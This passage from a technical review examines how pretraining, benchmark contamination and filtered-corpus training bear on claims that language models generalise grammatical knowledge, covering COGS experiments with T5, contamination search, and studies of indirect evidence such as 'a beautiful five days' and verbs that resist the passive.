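Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the withheld words in COGS in two ways. In the first, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", and searched C4 to make sure none of them occurred there. T5 splits such a string into smaller pieces already in its vocabulary. In the second, they added new entries to the vocabulary. The model represents each entry with an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and the new embeddings can't have occurred in pretraining because the researchers added them afterwards. They fine-tuned T5-base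 five times on each version.

They also wrote a control set of 12,000 sentences that use the withheld words only in the positions the model saw in training. If the model has seen "The hedgehog ate the cake", the control might be "The hedgehog ate the donut". This measures how well the model handles the new word without a new combination. The control has no new sentence structures, so the table gives the score on the lexical cases separately for a fair comparison.

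| Form of the withheld words | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases only | Control: same words, familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Long random strings | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Short random strings | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Long pronounceable strings | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| Short pronounceable strings | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
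| New embeddings, average of existing ones plus noise | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| Leftover embeddings never used in pretraining | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

The score on the whole set fell by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by at least 51 points with new embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

### Was the combination the problem, or the word?

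The control makes the conclusion less certain for the invented strings. The score fell by 17 to 22 points on the lexical cases and by 19 to 27 points on the control, so T5 had about as much trouble with "bahufowu" in a familiar position as in a new one. The whole drop on the lexical cases could therefore come from difficulty with unfamiliar words rather than a failure to combine them with new structures.

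Pretraining could have helped with "hedgehog" in two ways. T5 may have seen the combination that COGS withholds, which would invalidate the test. Or it may have learned that "hedgehog" behaves like "cat" and "dog", so that one example was enough to show how the word works in COGS. Invented strings remove both kinds of help, so the experiment can't separate them. It does show that the 83% figure doesn't measure what a model can do with a word it has seen only once.

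Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared six kinds of model, some of them pretrained, on several tests of compositional generalisation. They found that the choice of words in the tests can strongly affect the conclusions, and that the tests ranked the models more similarly when the words were carefully controlled. This is another reason to control the words, but it doesn't show which kind of help pretraining gave T5.

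Some of Orhan's other results suggest that having seen the English words isn't the whole explanation. A model pretrained only to translate German into French scored 83.4% on COGS, compared with 62.7% for the same network trained from scratch. A version of T5 pretrained mostly on program code scored 82.6%. Pretraining on protein sequences, by contrast, lowered the T5-base network's score from 32.3% to 16.1%. Pretraining on language or code seems to help in some general way, even when the model has rarely or never seen English words like "hedgehog".

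T5-base got 96% of the lexical cases right but only 5% of the structural ones. Any model with that pattern will score close to 83% overall, so the similar scores don't mean that these models learned equally much.

One can also object that T5 had never seen a COGS formula before fine-tuning, so withholding "hedgehog" as an object from the fine-tuning data is enough of a control. Kim and colleagues answer that this tests whether a model can adapt to a new task when certain words appear in new positions. They take COGS to be a test of whether someone who understands "X saw Y" thereby understands "Y saw X" without having seen it, which it can't test if the pretraining text contains "Y saw X". Both are reasonable things to test, and Orhan's 83% is a fair measure of adaptation.

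### New embeddings and more pretraining

When the new embeddings started from random values, T5-base scored 79.3% on the control but only 36.8% on the lexical generalisation cases. It could use a new word in a familiar position but often failed in a new one, so the new word alone can't explain the drop. The model was also able to produce the new words, since it had learned the training examples containing them perfectly and about 97% of its answers to the lexical cases included at least one.

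Kim and colleagues then asked whether pretraining itself caused the failure. They pretrained T5-small from scratch on different amounts of Wikipedia and fine-tuned each version on COGS with new embeddings. The last row shows the published T5-small, which Google pretrained on C4.

| Pretraining tokens | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
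| 1 million | 67.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| 5 million | 60.2% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 25 million | 53.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| 50 million | 51.6% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 million | 78.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 billion | 72.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 1 trillion (published model) | 27.9% | 32.6% | 80.2% |

The network without pretraining scored 75%, compared with 28% for the published one. Kim and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models or data grow. But the scores dropped until 50 million tokens, jumped to their highest value at 100 million, and then dropped again. The correlation between the amount of text and the score was weak (−0.29) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

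The control also suggests that models trained on up to a billion tokens mainly had trouble with the new words themselves, because their control scores are within nine points of their scores on the lexical cases. Only the published model has a much larger gap, 48 points, which suggests that something different happened there. But that model was trained on more text, on C4 instead of Wikipedia, and by Google's developers. With no models between a billion and a trillion tokens, it is hard to know which difference matters.

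It is also unclear what the human equivalent of a new embedding would be. T5's layers adjusted to the embeddings of its existing vocabulary over a trillion tokens of training, so a new embedding may be unfamiliar in a way that no new word is to a listener. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no equivalent human experiment, and that short pronounceable strings are closest to the invented words psychologists use. The embedding results are good evidence that T5 doesn't apply a rule like "the object goes here" regardless of the word, but weak evidence about how it would handle a new word in ordinary text.

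Depending on the comparison, pretraining may even have hurt performance with invented strings. Pretrained T5-base scored 64–69% with these strings, well above the 44% that Kim and colleagues report for T5-base without pretraining. But the much smaller T5-small scored 75% without pretraining, using new embeddings. Pretraining looks especially helpful for larger networks because they are harder to train from scratch on a dataset as small as COGS.

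### Five meanings of "out of distribution"

Kim and colleagues could say precisely what they wanted to keep out of the training data. But for most tests of pretrained models, "out of distribution" could mean at least five things, and each needs a different check. The table applies each meaning to the sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog".

| Meaning | What to check |
|---|---|
| The text is absent | Does this exact sentence occur in the training data? |
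| The construction is absent | Does any training sentence have "hedgehog" as an object? |
| The text is improbable | How probable is the sentence according to a model of the training text? |
| A different process produced it | Did the source of the sentence also supply training text? |
| It is unfamiliar to the model | Does the network's internal activity differ from its activity on ordinary text? |

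It is easiest to check that the exact test text is absent from the training data, but this is the weakest evidence that a test is out-of-distribution. A random held-out sentence is normally absent from the training data too, yet it is the standard example of an in-distribution test.

Absence of the construction is closer to what linguists want, but whether a construction counts as absent depends on how narrowly one describes it. "Hedgehog" as the object of "liked" may be rare on the web, "hedgehog" as an object of any verb is less rare, and animals as objects are very common. COGS uses the middle description, though the text itself doesn't determine which one to use.

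The structural cases of COGS show that a model may fail to use a construction in a new task even if the construction was common in its pretraining data. A subject with a modifier, as in "The cake on the table burned", is ordinary English, so C4, the corpus used to pretrain T5, must contain many examples. The pretrained T5-base got only about 5% of the structural cases right, and three larger versions of T5 got less than 1%.

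Confirming that a structure is absent would require analysing the grammar of the whole corpus. Kim and colleagues point out that applying the COGS control for deep nesting would require removing every sentence with three or more nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table" and retraining the model. They think it reasonably likely that six or more levels of nesting never occur in the pretraining data, but call this speculation.

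Improbability has the advantage of being a matter of degree, but almost any long sentence is improbable. If each word of an ordinary 20-word sentence has a probability of one in 50, the sentence has a probability of about one in 10³⁴. A three-word ungrammatical string whose words each have a probability of one in 1,000 is far more probable, at one in a billion. Dividing the log probability by length helps, but a sentence can still be improbable because of its topic rather than its grammar. The measure also risks being circular if the probabilities come from the model being tested.

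The fourth meaning, a different process, fits the idea of a training distribution best. In principle, researchers can check it by tracing where the text came from, for example by using text written after the model's training ended. But different processes often produce the same thing. One item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function for the same task, with different wording and code, in Olmo 3's training data. Similarly, the program used to create HANS generated sentences that anyone might have written.

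HANS differs from MultiNLI in its proportions: half of its pairs defeat a shortcut, which is very unlikely to happen in a set sampled from MultiNLI. A single sentence about doctors and lawyers cannot usefully be called in or out of distribution, so the term describes a whole test better than any one item.

Hupkes and colleagues offer a way to state such claims precisely. They imagine one underlying distribution of all the data in an experiment, and a property, τ, that determines which data go into each training or test set. In the hedgehog case, τ is the grammatical role of "hedgehog". For a network trained from scratch, the word appears only as a subject in the training data and only as an object in the test data. For T5, it still appears only as a subject in the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data almost certainly contain it in both roles, so the test is out of distribution in that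 property relative to fine-tuning but not relative to pretraining. Specifying the property and the training stage is more informative than arguing over whether COGS is out of distribution for T5.

### What a corpus search can establish

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text, so that anyone can look up a string of any length within seconds. They used it to look for *contamination*, the presence of test items in training data, in 24 benchmarks. Their program takes stretches of 50 characters from each item, moving forward one word at a time, and computes

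η = stretches found in the corpus / all stretches in the item

They call an item "dirty" if η is at least 80% and "clean" if it is below 20%. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus for pretraining, 27.7% of the sampled items from the knowledge test MMLU were dirty, as were 40.1% of those from SQuAD. None of the sampled HellaSwag items were dirty.

Xu and colleagues then used a language model to sort the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the question and correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated list of sentences. The SQuAD figure also needs some care, because for reading tests they searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so it is unsurprising to find them on the web.

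The results also vary a lot between corpora. The share of dirty SQuAD items was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33% in another. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was completely clean in both older corpora, but about 1% of it was dirty in the first of those crawls and 2% in the second. Test items spread when blogs and papers quote them or online quizzes copy them, so a test set that is clean in one corpus may be dirty in a later one. A match in a public crawl also doesn't prove that a particular company trained on that page.

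The method has a more basic problem with tests of grammar, whose sentences can be too short to contain a 50-character stretch. "The baby liked the hedgehog" has only 27 characters. Searching for shorter stretches would produce many accidental matches. String search also can't look for "hedgehog" as an object in general. A single hit for "liked the hedgehog" or "saw the hedgehog" would show that the control has failed, but no list of such searches could rule out every use of "hedgehog" as an object. Searching works well for Kim and colleagues' invented strings because a string that occurs nowhere can't occur as an object.

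Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their search finds only exact, case-sensitive matches. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such methods miss. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that are worded differently from a test item but give a model everything it needs to solve that item. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program selected the training texts most similar in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

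Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Xu and colleagues had classed at most 1.4% of MBPP problems as dirty in any of their corpora. The corpora differ, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the filters that several developers use to remove test items from training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

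To measure the effect on scores, they then used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched. They wrote new versions of half of the puzzles and mixed these into the fine-tuning data at four duplicates per item in 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the half they had not rewritten was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were only similar to the MuSR puzzles made little difference.

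Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains reached new items of the same benchmark but mostly not related benchmarks. The evidence that gains mostly failed to reach related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, so an improvement would have been hard to detect there. Duplicates of MBPP problems did raise its score on a related programming test from 55% to 67%.

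They also discuss the objection that none of this matters in practice, since developers can try to include every common task in the training data. They accept that a model might be useful even if all its generalisation were shallow, but want developers to say so openly. That reply is enough for products, but it doesn't help with Linzen's question about what a learner can do with language it has not been trained on.

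The idea of a semantic duplicate is hard to apply to grammar. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, any sentence that could teach a model subject-verb agreement would be a duplicate of "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", and learning English from text would be contamination. With a programming problem, we can at least ask whether someone has already solved the same problem, but whether an example of a grammatical rule gives away the answer or is fair evidence depends on what we think the learner should have to work out alone.

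### Unfamiliarity inside the model

If the training data are secret or too large to describe, one could instead look at how the model processes the test inputs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text "blurry" for models trained on the web. It tries to detect unusual inputs from how a model's activations (the numbers it computes from a text) change from layer to layer.

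*At the Edge of Understanding* describes a similar method in more detail. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes the activations as a combination of a few "concepts" from a large set. An unusual input should need more concepts, or rarer ones, and the redescription should be less accurate. The researchers combine these signs into one score:

score = (error of the redescription / typical error) + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

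Here zᵢ is how strongly concept i is active, and pᵢ is how often it was active on the autoencoder's training text. The weight is zero for a concept that is active half the time and about 4.6 for one that is active 1% of the time.

The researchers first tested the idea where they knew the training distribution. They trained a small model on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, then gave it text with typos. When every word had a typo, the model's activations involved nearly 30% more concepts than with clean text, and the number rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words. In this case, the number of concepts tracks distance from the training data.

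They then added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active concepts rose. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose activations outsiders can't see, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. But the web is full of typos, so Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included misspelt text. A typo can also remove information needed to answer a question, which would lower any reader's score. The autoencoder for Llama learned its concepts from conversations with chatbots, so the rise in active concepts may only mean that the text is unlike a chat.

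Using such a score to *define* what is out of distribution has a deeper problem. A model that has learned a general rule may process a new sentence much as it processes old ones, because it treats them all as instances of the same rule. The better a model generalises, the fewer sentences would then count as out of distribution for it, and handling the others correctly would never count as out-of-distribution generalisation.

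Conversely, a model can be confident but wrong under a subtle shift, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, which distinguishes detecting unusual inputs from answering them correctly. The sentences in HANS, for example, are short and made of common words, so there is no obvious reason for a model that relies on word overlap to register "The lawyer visited the doctors" as unusual, even when it gives the wrong answer.

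## What do models learn when the training data is controlled?

Nobody can list everything in a web-trained model's training data, but researchers can train a smaller model on ordinary text that they have searched and edited. If they remove every example of a construction and the model still learns it, the model must have learned it from something other than those examples. Training sentences that contain the construction are *direct evidence* for it, and sentences that lack it but help the model learn it are *indirect evidence*.

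### Removing one construction at a time

The method, *filtered-corpus training*, has four steps:

1. Choose a construction for which minimal pairs exist.
2. Write a program that finds every sentence containing the construction, and delete those sentences from the corpus.
3. Train one model on the full corpus and an otherwise identical model on the filtered one.
4. Test both models on the minimal pairs and compare their accuracy.

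In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues studied 15 constructions from BLiMP by filtering each one out of a separate copy of the training corpus. They started with 3.05 million sentences from Wikipedia and used an automatic parser to find the constructions. They then cut all 16 corpora, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences so that every model had about the same amount of text. They trained five Transformers and five LSTMs on each corpus, all with 67 or 68 million weights.

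One filter deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet". This removed 18.5% of the corpus. The test is whether the model then prefers "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". The filtered text still has simple subjects that agree with their verbs, and phrases like "a sketch of lights" as objects. A model could work out the agreement if it had learned from the objects that such a phrase is about the sketch.

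Twelve of the filters removed a whole structure in this way. The other three removed a construction only where it involved the words BLiMP uses. For example, the passive filter deleted passives of the verbs in the test and left all other passives in the corpus.

| What the filter removed | Test pair | Change for Transformers | Change for LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | −7.9 points | −23.2 points |
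| Words like "ever" after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | −29.3 | −6.9 |
| Subjects that use the nouns in the test | The dress / dresses crumples | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| Average over all the filters | | −4.6 | −5.4 |

On the pairs that matched the filter, the Transformers' average accuracy fell only from about 73% to 69%. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can learn many constructions without seeing them. The indirect evidence is easy to guess for some constructions but not for others. For instance, English speakers don't say "No actor arrived at at most six lakes", and it is unclear what else in Wikipedia would teach a model to avoid this.

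The Transformers were much better than the LSTMs at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, but their average drops did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This agrees with Linzen's earlier point that average word prediction can't be used to measure grammatical knowledge.

Accuracy also understates how much the models had relied on direct evidence. A model trained on the full corpus might assign the grammatical sentence 20 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, and a model trained on the filtered corpus only twice the probability, yet both get the item right. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally weakened the models' preferences in this way, and that accuracy held up where the original preference was strong enough for the model to still favour the grammatical sentence.

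### "A beautiful five days"

English normally puts "a" before a singular noun, and a number before an adjective. The phrase "a beautiful five days" breaks both rules, yet speakers accept it. Misra and Mahowald (2024) chose this construction for *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* because it is rare. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million tokens, or about 0.02% of its sentences.

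They tested their models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each had four spoiled versions, along the lines of "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". To compare the versions fairly, they adjusted for length and for how common the individual words are:

score = (1 / length) × log (probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone)

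An item counted as correct only if the model scored the good version above all four others. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of items right. New models trained after the researchers removed all 2,448 examples still got 47% right.

A model that scored all five versions at random would rank the good one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses, but the four comparisons aren't independent because each includes the same good sentence. The result of 47% is well above both figures. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words got 0%, so short word sequences don't explain the result.

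The researchers also replaced the construction with a scrambled one, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained models on that. These models passed only 37% of the tests on the scrambled construction, although they had seen it thousands of times. Models did better on a real construction they had never seen, presumably because the rest of English supports it.

To find out what supports it, Misra and Mahowald also removed other constructions, always replacing them with unrelated text to keep the corpus the same size.

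| Also removed or changed | Number of cases | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Clearly less probable |
| These and other plural measures treated as singular, like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Clearly less probable |
| "A" followed by an adjective, made only as common as "a" followed by a number | 571,874 | Clearly less probable |
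| Random sentences, as a control | 571,874 | Smaller than in the three cases above |

The models had apparently learned from phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is" that English can treat a plural amount as a single thing. These effects were much weaker when the corpus still contained examples of the construction itself. Models also generally learned more from 1,224 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from 1,224 that repeated the same ones.

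Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, used a similar approach to study the order of words before a noun. They split every phrase like "two fluffy dogs" into "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", so that the models never saw two such modifiers together. The models still preferred the normal English order in 70% to 76% of 150 test items. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people learning an artificial language in similar experiments usually show the strongest preference for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The models may therefore have arrived at a similar order for different reasons.

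### Did the filter catch everything?

A model could seem to generalise from indirect evidence because the filter missed some direct evidence. Most studies depend on an automatic parser, and parsers make mistakes. When Patil and colleagues ran their filters on the test sentences, the filters recognised between 92% and 100% of them. Those sentences are short and built from templates, while Wikipedia's are often longer and more complicated.

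Even a good filter can leave many examples of a common construction in the corpus. If the filter for subjects like "a sketch of lights" removed 95% of the real cases and nothing else, nearly 30,000 would have remained. To reduce this risk, Patil and colleagues deliberately made their filters overly broad.

Misra and Mahowald dealt with the problem more directly. They checked by hand a sample of sentences that might contain their construction, and found that their final filter had caught 17 of the 18 real examples in the sample. The one it missed was probably a typing error. To simulate 300 examples slipping through, they then added 300 examples of a scrambled construction to the corpus and trained new models. This hardly changed the scores on either the scrambled construction or the real one, so leaks of that size probably don't explain the 47%.

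Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld searched their corpus for phrases like "those two were very fast", which their procedure would have left in place and which would show that "those" comes before "two". They found none, which is surprising for 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The parser may have analysed such phrases differently.

### Verbs that resist the passive

In the studies so far, the model should extend a pattern to new cases, but some patterns have exceptions that it should not override. Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong. Speakers may never have heard that sentence, but they have probably never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept the second one. A learner therefore has to distinguish forms that are missing from its input because they are wrong from forms that are missing by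 chance.

In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) first measured which verbs resist the passive. They asked 84 English speakers to rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100, and kept the answers of the 60 who had judged the control sentences sensibly. For ordinary verbs like "push" and "wash", the passive scored 8.9 points lower than the active on average. When "last", "take" and "require" were used with a length of time, it scored 61.9 points lower. For verbs like "emit" and "discharge", which linguists had listed as resisting the passive, the difference was only 8.4 points.

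The researchers then trained GPT-2-sized models on 100 million words of web text and calculated the same difference from sentence probabilities. Across the 28 verbs, the models' differences correlated with people's at 0.91. A model that only counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68. The main models agreed with people much less on an older set of 475 verbs, at 0.42. People's ratings in the older set were less consistent with one another, but this explains only part of the gap.

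Leong and Linzen tested two explanations of how the models learned the exceptions. One is that a learner who often hears a verb in the active and hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. To test this, they deleted sentences from the training data until an ordinary verb had the same ratio of actives to passives as an exceptional one.

| | "Last" | "Drop" before | "Drop" after |
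|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences with an object | 723 | 3,279 | 3,253 |
| Passive sentences | 4 | 1,146 | 18 |
| Actives per passive | about 181 | about 3 | about 181 |

They did this for twelve pairs of verbs. In every pair, training on the edited text made the ordinary verb's passive less acceptable to the models. But in eleven pairs it remained more acceptable than the exceptional verb's passive, so the ratio can't be the only thing the models learn from.

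The other explanation is that the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change. Dropping a cup affects the cup, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour. Leong and Linzen put verbs that resist the passive into training sentences about more ordinary actions, such as "the pilot lasted it into the water". This raised the models' acceptability scores for passives of "cost" and "resemble", but not consistently for those of "last".

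In a final experiment they added an invented verb that occurred only in the active, between 0 and 2,000 times. The more often it occurred, the less acceptable its passive was to the models, as the first explanation predicts. The second explanation predicts that the passive is more acceptable if the verb describes actions that change their object, but it was slightly *less* acceptable (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen count this as further support for the role of meaning, although the effect is the opposite of their prediction. The evidence for an effect of frequency is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effect of meaning.

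Their parser missed 24 of 500 likely passives, and 10 of 500 sentences it labelled as passive were not passive. These errors matter less here than in the other studies, because the aim was to make passives rare, not to eliminate them.

### Learning about a new word

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion. They added sentences to the training text rather than deleting them. These sentences contained invented words, each of which appeared between 0 and 100 times, and the researchers tested what the model had learned about each word. In one test, the model had to choose between "*wug* has devoted herself" and "*wug* has devoted himself", where *wug* stands for the new word.

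| Kind of evidence | What the model saw in training |
|---|---|
| Direct | *wug* has devoted herself |
| Same structure, other words | *wug* is painting herself |
| Different structure and words | *wug* judges her work |

The models learned from the direct evidence, though some of the seven grammatical phenomena took more examples than others. For certain phenomena, they learned nothing from sentences with the same structure but different words, even after many examples. They rarely learned anything from sentences with a different structure, whereas a person who read "*wug* judges her work" would immediately expect *wug* to take "herself".

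Oba and colleagues tested a different ability from Patil and colleagues, so their results don't contradict each other. Patil and colleagues' models had to apply a rule to familiar words in a structure they hadn't seen. Oba and colleagues' models had to learn a fact about an unfamiliar word, such as its gender, from a few dozen sentences and then use it elsewhere. T5 had often failed at this too, but Kim and colleagues added its new words only after pretraining, while Oba and colleagues included theirs in the vocabulary from the start.

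The two studies also define "direct evidence" differently. Patil and colleagues count any sentence with the construction, whereas Oba and colleagues count only the test sentence itself, so a model given direct evidence can pass by remembering it. Patil and colleagues' definition would also include "*wug* is painting herself", which would make the models' failure to learn from that sentence look even worse.

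However, the training text had only 16 million words, about a fifth the size of Patil and colleagues' full corpus. A model has to learn how "herself" works before it can use that word to learn anything about a *wug*, and some of these models may not have learned it well enough. Oba and colleagues limit their conclusion to small-scale settings.

### Tracing what the model learned from

Filtering shows that indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Misra and Mahowald could test only the constructions they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same 15 phenomena as Patil and colleagues and trained five Transformers in nearly the same way. They then estimated how much each of the 2.4 million training sentences had contributed to the models' success, rather than choosing constructions to test in advance.

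In principle, one could delete a sentence, retrain the model and see what changes. With millions of sentences this is impossible, so they used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect from the trained model. The basic formula is

change in test loss if sentence i is removed ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the loss (the model's prediction error) on sentence i responds to small changes in the weights, and q describes the same thing for the test items. If the two vectors point in similar directions, learning the sentence also improves the test result, and removing it should make the result worse. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the weights move, and it is used to discount changes that would raise that loss steeply. For a network with millions of weights, H has to be approximated. Dai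 and colleagues also rescaled the result so that sentences with large effects on everything wouldn't dominate.

The method needs a test loss that changes smoothly, whereas a minimal pair is simply right or wrong. They therefore used

m = log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical)

loss = −log (1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

A pair has little weight in this calculation if the model already gives the grammatical sentence a much higher probability. The weight is 0.5 when the two sentences are equally probable and 1/51, or about 0.02, when the grammatical one is 50 times as probable.

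For each phenomenon, they ranked all the training sentences by influence, set aside those that Patil and colleagues' filter would have deleted, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. They deleted these sentences, trained a new model from the same starting weights, and tested it on minimal pairs they had not used in the ranking. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words.

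Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen because they shared words with the test items lowered accuracy less. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on any other.

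These influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test items than random sentences did. But in the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure it, they shared some of the grammatical structure that the filter looks for at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For the test pair "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves / itself", one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and a matching reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. Related phenomena also shared more of their evidence than unrelated ones did, at an average of 11.7% compared with 5.8%.

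Some of this evidence is indirect only in a narrow sense. For the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch / this sketches", one of the influential sentences contained "those products", a plain example of the same kind of agreement. It counts as indirect because the filter removes such phrases only for nouns in the test, and "products" isn't one of them. The researchers also didn't check a sample of the 60,000 sentences by hand, so some may contain the exact construction.

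The biggest losses also need careful interpretation, because they occurred mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned from the full corpus. On pairs like "Should I ever join? / I should ever join", the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Removing sentences may have shifted an arbitrary preference for one template over another instead of destroying any knowledge. A small drop on such a phenomenon in Patil and colleagues' experiment is also poor evidence of generalisation, since the models had little knowledge to lose. An exception is "only" with words like "ever", on which the original models scored 82%. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by about 42 points more than removing random sentences did, so the models' knowledge depended on a small part of the corpus.

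For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues could also delete 60,000 sentences of *direct* evidence, and this did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. They picked the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so the comparison doesn't show that direct evidence matters less per sentence. Direct evidence was more common among the most influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole. The comparison does show how much support for a construction can remain after a filter has removed every example of it. The test is then out of distribution with respect to that construction, but the training text may still contain tens of thousands of sentences that give indirect evidence for the right answer.

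### Up to 5.6 billion tokens

All these experiments used at most 100 million tokens, plus, in some cases, a few hundred thousand added words. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered a much larger corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens for four phenomena. They mainly wanted to check whether influence functions work, but first they had to establish that removing a phenomenon stops a model from learning it.

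In the two largest corpora, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The table gives two of them. "Negative polarity" refers to words like "anymore", which need a negation or something similar. In standard English, "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" isn't. For questions, an example pair is "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?".

| Training tokens | Negative polarity, full corpus | Negative polarity, filtered | Questions, full corpus | Questions, filtered |
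|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| 130 million | 41.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 44.5% |

The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", as opposed to the ungrammatical "There are all cars". The models did well on these even after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples.

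Filtering lowered these models' scores much more than those of Patil and colleagues' models, probably because the filters were broader. Patil and colleagues removed words like "ever" from one environment at a time, for example after "only", and left them in place after "not". Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with the phenomenon in general, which left much less related evidence to generalise from. They had also chosen phenomena that they expected to depend on particular training examples. The amount of training data alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because filtering already lowered the negative polarity score by 16 points with 68 million tokens. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and the negative polarity test had only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

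They also raise doubt about whether the earlier studies found real generalisation. Accuracy that stays modestly above chance after filtering might instead come from words that still tend to occur near each other in the remaining text. In an invented example, a model might prefer "the actresses healed themselves" to "the actresses healed herself" only because "actresses" often appears close to "themselves".

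This doubt applies more to some results than others. Misra and Mahowald's word-counting models failed completely, and Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that the strength of the association between modifiers and nouns didn't predict their models' preferences. But in Leong and Linzen's study, simple counts of three-word sequences reproduced a good part of the pattern. Patil and colleagues reported no such comparison, so the question is open for most of their 15 phenomena. However, many of their test sentences contain a misleading word close to the verb, such as "lights" in "a sketch of lights", and in those sentences nearby words alone would favour the wrong answer.

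Influence functions gave mixed results. With the best method for each phenomenon, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the phenomenon for "There are few cars", but only up to 30% did for reflexives like "himself". Many of the other influential sentences were related in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself". These results generally support the approach of Dai and colleagues, who also retrained their models to confirm the effect rather than relying on the scores alone.

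### Training on as much language as a child hears

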